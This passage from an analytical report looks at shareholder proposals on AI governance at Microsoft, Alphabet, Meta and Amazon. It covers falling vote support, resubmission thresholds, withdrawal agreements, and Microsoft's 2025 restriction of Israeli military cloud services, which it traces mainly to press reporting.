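The fall in support for AI proposals partly reflects a wider change among investors. Mishra reports that ISS found support for these proposals up to mid-2025 followed the general decline for environmental and social proposals. AI proposals lost less support than the rest, except for AI proposals on environmental subjects, where As You Sow has focused its effort. Support fell despite public commitments to responsible AI. Mishra mentions an investor coalition on ethical AI whose members managed more than $8.5 trillion in February 2024.

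Proxy advisers might have contributed to the fall in support. Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 AI proposals that went to a vote between January 2023 and June 2024, and ISS supported six of the seven for which Cavé and colleagues knew its recommendation. Their survey ends just before support fell, so it doesn't show whether either adviser then became more sceptical.

Earlier votes give some idea of how much the advisers matter. Both opposed the misinformation proposal at Microsoft in 2023 because they thought the company already disclosed enough, but it still won 21.2% of the vote, according to PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*. In 2024 Glass Lewis backed the proposals that won more than 20% at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros, but most of the others it backed that year did not reach 20%, partly because of founders' votes.

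### The NLPC's lost votes at Microsoft

Support for the NLPC's proposal at Microsoft fell from 36.2% to 13.4% in one year, the sharpest fall in the table. Shareholders cast about 5.1 billion votes on the proposal in 2025, so the drop was nearly 1.2 billion votes at that turnout. Small shareholders could hardly account for that many, so some of Microsoft's largest investors must have changed sides, or many institutions followed an adviser that did.

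The proposal's wording does not explain the drop in support, because the NLPC made essentially the same request both times. A general retreat from proposals about technology does not explain it either, since the two human rights proposals won over a quarter of the votes at the same meeting. Investors were also still interested in training data. Six months later, the NLPC's version won roughly a third of the independent votes at Meta and Alphabet, not far below its share at Microsoft in 2024.

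That suggests a cause specific to Microsoft, most likely better disclosure. By 2025 its board could describe the company's training data and cite new disclosure laws, and both proxy advisers had accepted a similar answer from the company in 2023. This is an inference from the pattern of votes. A change in one adviser's recommendation could also have produced the result, and the new disclosures might have prompted that change.

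If the 2025 vote was low because investors thought Microsoft had told them enough, it is a poor measure of whether they care about training data.

### Which proposals companies can now exclude

In their second votes at Microsoft, As You Sow's oil and gas proposal won 8.8% and the NLPC's proposal won 13.4%. Both fell short of the 15% they needed to be sure of returning. Microsoft can exclude them for that reason through its 2028 meeting, but it may still choose to include them.

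The NLPC also fell short on its second votes at Meta and Alphabet, as did the climate proposal at Alphabet. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* states that the Alphabet proposals can return in 2027, but it wrongly applies the 15% test after three years instead of after two votes. Vancity's proposal, which received 9.3%, probably counts as the second vote on AI misinformation at Alphabet, after Arjuna and Open MIC's in 2024. If so, the result could keep all three groups off the 2027 ballot.

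The thresholds are much harder to meet at companies with dual-class shares, because the founders' votes count in full. At Meta in 2026, 15% of all votes on the NLPC's proposal equalled about 49% of the independent votes, and the 25% needed after a third vote equalled about 81%. A proposal can therefore win a third of the independent votes, as the NLPC's did, and still be excluded from later ballots.

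As You Sow is better placed at Amazon, where its proposal won 18.4% on a second vote, enough to be resubmitted. A third vote would have to reach 25%, more than the proposal has won so far, so the campaign may have only one more attempt before Amazon can exclude it for low support. At Meta, 6.9% is enough for resubmission after one vote but not after two, so the proposal's status depends on whether Meta's shareholders had already voted on substantially the same subject.

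The human rights due diligence proposal at Microsoft won 26.3% of the vote in 2025, clearing even the highest threshold. Shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December. Its filers now hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as the filers held in 2025. That is still a tiny part of the company, so the result will again depend on the large institutions.

All these thresholds would disappear if the SEC rescinded Rule 14a-8. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027 regardless, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

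## What companies agreed to or changed

Withdrawal agreements are the best evidence that an AI proposal changed what a company did, because each contains a promise from the company to the proponent. Changes after a vote are harder to trace to a campaign, because by then the board has defeated the proposal and has no obligation to its proponent.

### Withdrawal agreements

The AFL-CIO said it withdrew its 2024 proposals at Disney and Comcast after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI (Hudson, 2024, *Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks*). The union had asked Comcast for the same kind of report as Netflix, on the company's use of AI and the board's role, according to PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp*.

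A promise to disclose more is looser than a promise to publish that report. A company could keep the looser promise with a few paragraphs on its website that don't mention the board's role. The union still gave up a public vote at both companies, so it presumably valued the promises more than a losing vote with respectable support.

Investors won a more specific commitment from Microsoft before the current AI campaigns began. In June 2021, shareholders working with Open MIC and Investor Advocates for Social Justice asked for an independent report on how the company applied its human rights policy to government customers. According to Open MIC, Microsoft agreed that October to commission a report covering police, immigration and other government contracts, and the shareholders withdrew their request.

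The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the assessment, which came out in June 2023 and covered the cloud and AI services that Microsoft licensed to US police and immigration agencies. The firm found no direct evidence that these services had caused or contributed to human rights harms, but it made 23 recommendations, including that Microsoft consider assessing its relationships with military agencies. More than two years later, a campaign briefing for investors, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, noted that Microsoft had not publicly confirmed doing so. Microsoft had kept its promise to the shareholders to commission and publish an assessment, but it had not promised to follow the recommendations.

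At the NLPC's request, Microsoft agreed in September 2026 to preserve shareholders' right to put proposals on the ballot through 2027. This is the most recent agreement, and it does not concern training data. Holloway reported it a week after the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. The newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes the outcome as a win by settlement. The NLPC has filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle.

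The agreement protects the NLPC's political opponents as much as the NLPC itself. Microsoft gave up little, since it only agreed to forgo, for about a year, a freedom that the SEC has not yet granted. The agreement may not help the NLPC's own AI campaign at Microsoft. If the company keeps the current resubmission thresholds, it can still exclude the training-data proposal because of the low vote in 2025.

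### Changes after votes

Open MIC's campaigns page lists several promises that companies made in response to its earlier proposals. For its campaign on AI misinformation at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, the page lists only votes. It also lists no promise from Alphabet in response to the 2025 proposal on data centres, which Trillium and Zevin Asset Management filed with Open MIC's support. Advocacy groups usually publicise their successes, so the three companies probably made no formal promise to Open MIC on either subject.

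Microsoft has nevertheless published more about how it governs AI since its shareholders began voting on the subject. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its internal standard for responsible AI, and reports more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026.

These figures provide some of what the NLPC requested, but they measure only effort. Shareholders would learn more from the number of reviews that led Microsoft to change a product or turn down a customer. The NLPC was still not satisfied by December 2025. When it presented its proposal for the second time, it again cited copyright lawsuits, the partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft's past handling of customer data (NLPC, 2025). Separately from the NLPC's campaign, new disclosure laws in Europe and California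 gave Microsoft reasons to publish more.

As You Sow's AI proposals have achieved less. Its two oil and gas proposals at Microsoft went to a vote, as did the three data-centre proposals that it and its partners filed in 2026, so none of the five ended in a withdrawal agreement. Microsoft's board opposed the oil and gas report in 2024 and again in 2025, which suggests that the first vote, with 9.7% in favour, did not persuade it. Amazon's board also kept opposing the data-centre report after it won a fifth of the votes.

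Any of the data-centre companies could still tighten its energy commitments for reasons other than the campaign, such as local opposition to gas plants. As You Sow uses that opposition as an argument in its campaign, so it would struggle to show whether the campaign or the opposition had caused the change.

### Microsoft's restriction of Israeli military services

In September 2025 Microsoft went further than any of the campaigns' reports would have required and cut off part of a customer's service. Shareholders had filed their human rights proposal that July. Journalists and Microsoft's own employees were pressing the company over the same customer, the Israeli military. The campaign briefing and Microsoft's statements give this sequence:

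| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The Guardian and the Associated Press report that Israel's military relied on Microsoft technology in Gaza |
| 15 May 2025 | Microsoft announces that its first review found no evidence of harm |
| 1 July 2025 | 59 shareholders file the human rights proposal |
| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian reports that an Israeli military unit used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls |
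| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft opens a second review |
| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft disables some cloud storage and AI services |
| 5 November 2025 | Microsoft announces a new reporting channel for employees |
| 5 December 2025 | Shareholders vote on the proposal |
| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft publishes a summary of the second review |

Microsoft's own explanation for the September restriction, its timing, and what it restricted all suggest that press coverage prompted it, rather than the shareholder proposal.

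Microsoft (2025) attributed its first review to concerns from employees and the public. When the company cut off the services, its president, Brad Smith, wrote *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, which thanked The Guardian for its reporting and did not mention shareholders. Only Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* listed shareholders among those who had raised concerns, and it too tied the second review to The Guardian's allegations.

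The proposal's supporters similarly wrote in their briefing that Microsoft acted "only after persistent media reporting and employee and public outcry". This account suited their argument that Microsoft's own checks do not work, but they passed up the chance to claim some of the credit.

The timing fits that account. Microsoft's first review ended before the shareholders filed, and its second began nine days after The Guardian's article and 45 days after the filing. Microsoft had also investigated press reports before. Journalists had reported that AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company Microsoft had invested in, supplied technology used to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and then sold its stake, although the investigators found no mass surveillance.

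Nor did the shareholders ask for the restriction. Microsoft could have published the report they requested while continuing to serve the Israeli unit.

Before the second review, The Guardian had given Microsoft a specific allegation to check, based partly on leaked documents and on sources inside Israeli intelligence. Shareholders writing 500 words from public sources could hardly have done the same. Microsoft again hired Covington & Burling, which did not open the customer's files. The firm found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story in Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, emails and staff messages. Some of that evidence was probably in Microsoft's files during the first review.

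The influence of employees is harder to separate from that of the press. Smith announced the restriction in a message to staff and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. Their protests did not stop Microsoft from clearing itself in May, but may have made a second clearance much harder to defend.

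### Microsoft's later changes to its checks

Shareholders more plausibly had some influence over what Microsoft did next. On 5 November 2025, Smith told staff about "Trusted Technology Review", a channel where they can report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops and deploys its technology. He also said Microsoft was strengthening its review before signing contracts that need extra human rights checks.

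The company sent the same message to its shareholders a month before they voted. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) says it did so because the message "pertains to the subject matter of Proposal 9", the human rights proposal. Microsoft evidently thought the changes might affect the vote. This does not prove the proposal caused them, because Smith had already promised in September to share lessons from the review. The approaching vote may have affected when Microsoft announced the changes more than whether it made them.

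The June 2026 summary sets out a longer programme. Microsoft promised to:

- improve its review of national security contracts before signing them
- look again at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States
- review its policies on acceptable use periodically, as circumstances change
- give employees clearer guidance on those policies
- give employees more ways to raise concerns

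Some of Microsoft's measures resemble what the shareholders wanted. Microsoft wrote of strengthening its due diligence in "conflict-affected and high-risk areas", a phrase that also appears in the campaign briefing. But the phrase is standard in business and human rights, so both sides would probably have used it anyway. Microsoft says the measures came from its own ideas and Covington & Burling's suggestions.

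*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use of its tech* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) also reported the promise on security clearances. That promise fits the press investigation much better than the shareholders' request, which does not mention clearances. Journalists had alleged that some of Microsoft's staff in Israel, including veterans of the intelligence unit involved, understood what the military was doing with the cloud.

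The summary does not contain the assessment shareholders requested. Microsoft describes its checks and how it will improve them, but does not judge how well they had worked. The filers repeated their request in the 2026 proposal that IPJC published. Their complaint that Microsoft left out its method is a little unfair, since the company explained that the investigators used business records and did not access customer data. They are right that Microsoft accepted no responsibility for harm and offered no remedy.

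Investor Advocates for Social Justice also doubts that employees will feel safe raising concerns. It points out that, weeks after The Guardian's August story, Microsoft fired four workers who had protested against its role in the war. Anonymous reporting may reassure some of their colleagues, but its value will depend on whether Microsoft acts on the reports. So far, the company has promised only to follow up.

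### Private talks

Companies and proponents often negotiate in private, so a campaign may have had more influence than these documents show. Ekō, which helped to organise the proposal at Microsoft, told co-filers that once they had filed, they must not discuss it publicly or internally, including by email (*Hold Microsoft to Account for It’s Reported Role in the Gaza Genocide*). Dozens of co-filers were under this rule, so their silence is poor evidence that the talks achieved nothing.

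Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Crediting shareholders with a change may encourage them to file again, and an advocacy group can use a claimed victory to attract supporters. Internal records showing what Microsoft planned before July 2025 and what changed after the filing would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

### The value of a losing vote

Proponents argue that a proposal can change a company without winning a majority, and Open MIC gives an example from Apple. Investors led by Azzad Asset Management asked Apple to explain why it removed apps from its App Store, particularly in China. Their proposal won nearly 32% of the vote, which Open MIC considered well above the level that often changes company policy. When the investors filed again, Apple promised to publish the number of removals and the reasons for them, and the investors withdrew the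 proposal.

A shareholder proposal that loses can still influence a company because of who voted for it. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global and a major proxy adviser backed the human rights proposal at Microsoft in 2025, according to ADL, which opposed it. Directors may want to keep the support of such investors even after winning easily. ADL, however, called the vote of more than 70% against the proposal a decisive rejection.

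The Apple example is weaker evidence of what campaigns with lower support can achieve. As You Sow's proposals at Microsoft won less than a third of the vote share that Apple's critics won, and a board can more easily dismiss 9% as the usual dissenters. Open MIC's list covers successes, so it gives little indication of how often low votes lead to nothing.

Some critics object to the proposals themselves. Rinkerman argues that judgements about what is ethical can be subjective or reflect an advocate's other political and economic goals. A more practical objection is that even a successful proposal may produce a report that changes little. Foley Hoag's assessment, which shareholders obtained, lends this some support. It pointed to Microsoft's military customers, yet two years later a newspaper had to expose surveillance by one of them. The assessment's recommendation did not mention Israel,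 so following it might not have uncovered this surveillance.

The assessment was still useful. Foley Hoag had warned that Microsoft's teams did not typically follow formal procedures for identifying human rights risks, and three years later Microsoft promised changes that address part of that problem. But the shareholders' agreement was weak because it ended once the assessment was published. If they had also gotten Microsoft to promise to report on each of the 23 recommendations, the company would have had to explain publicly what it had done about its military contracts.
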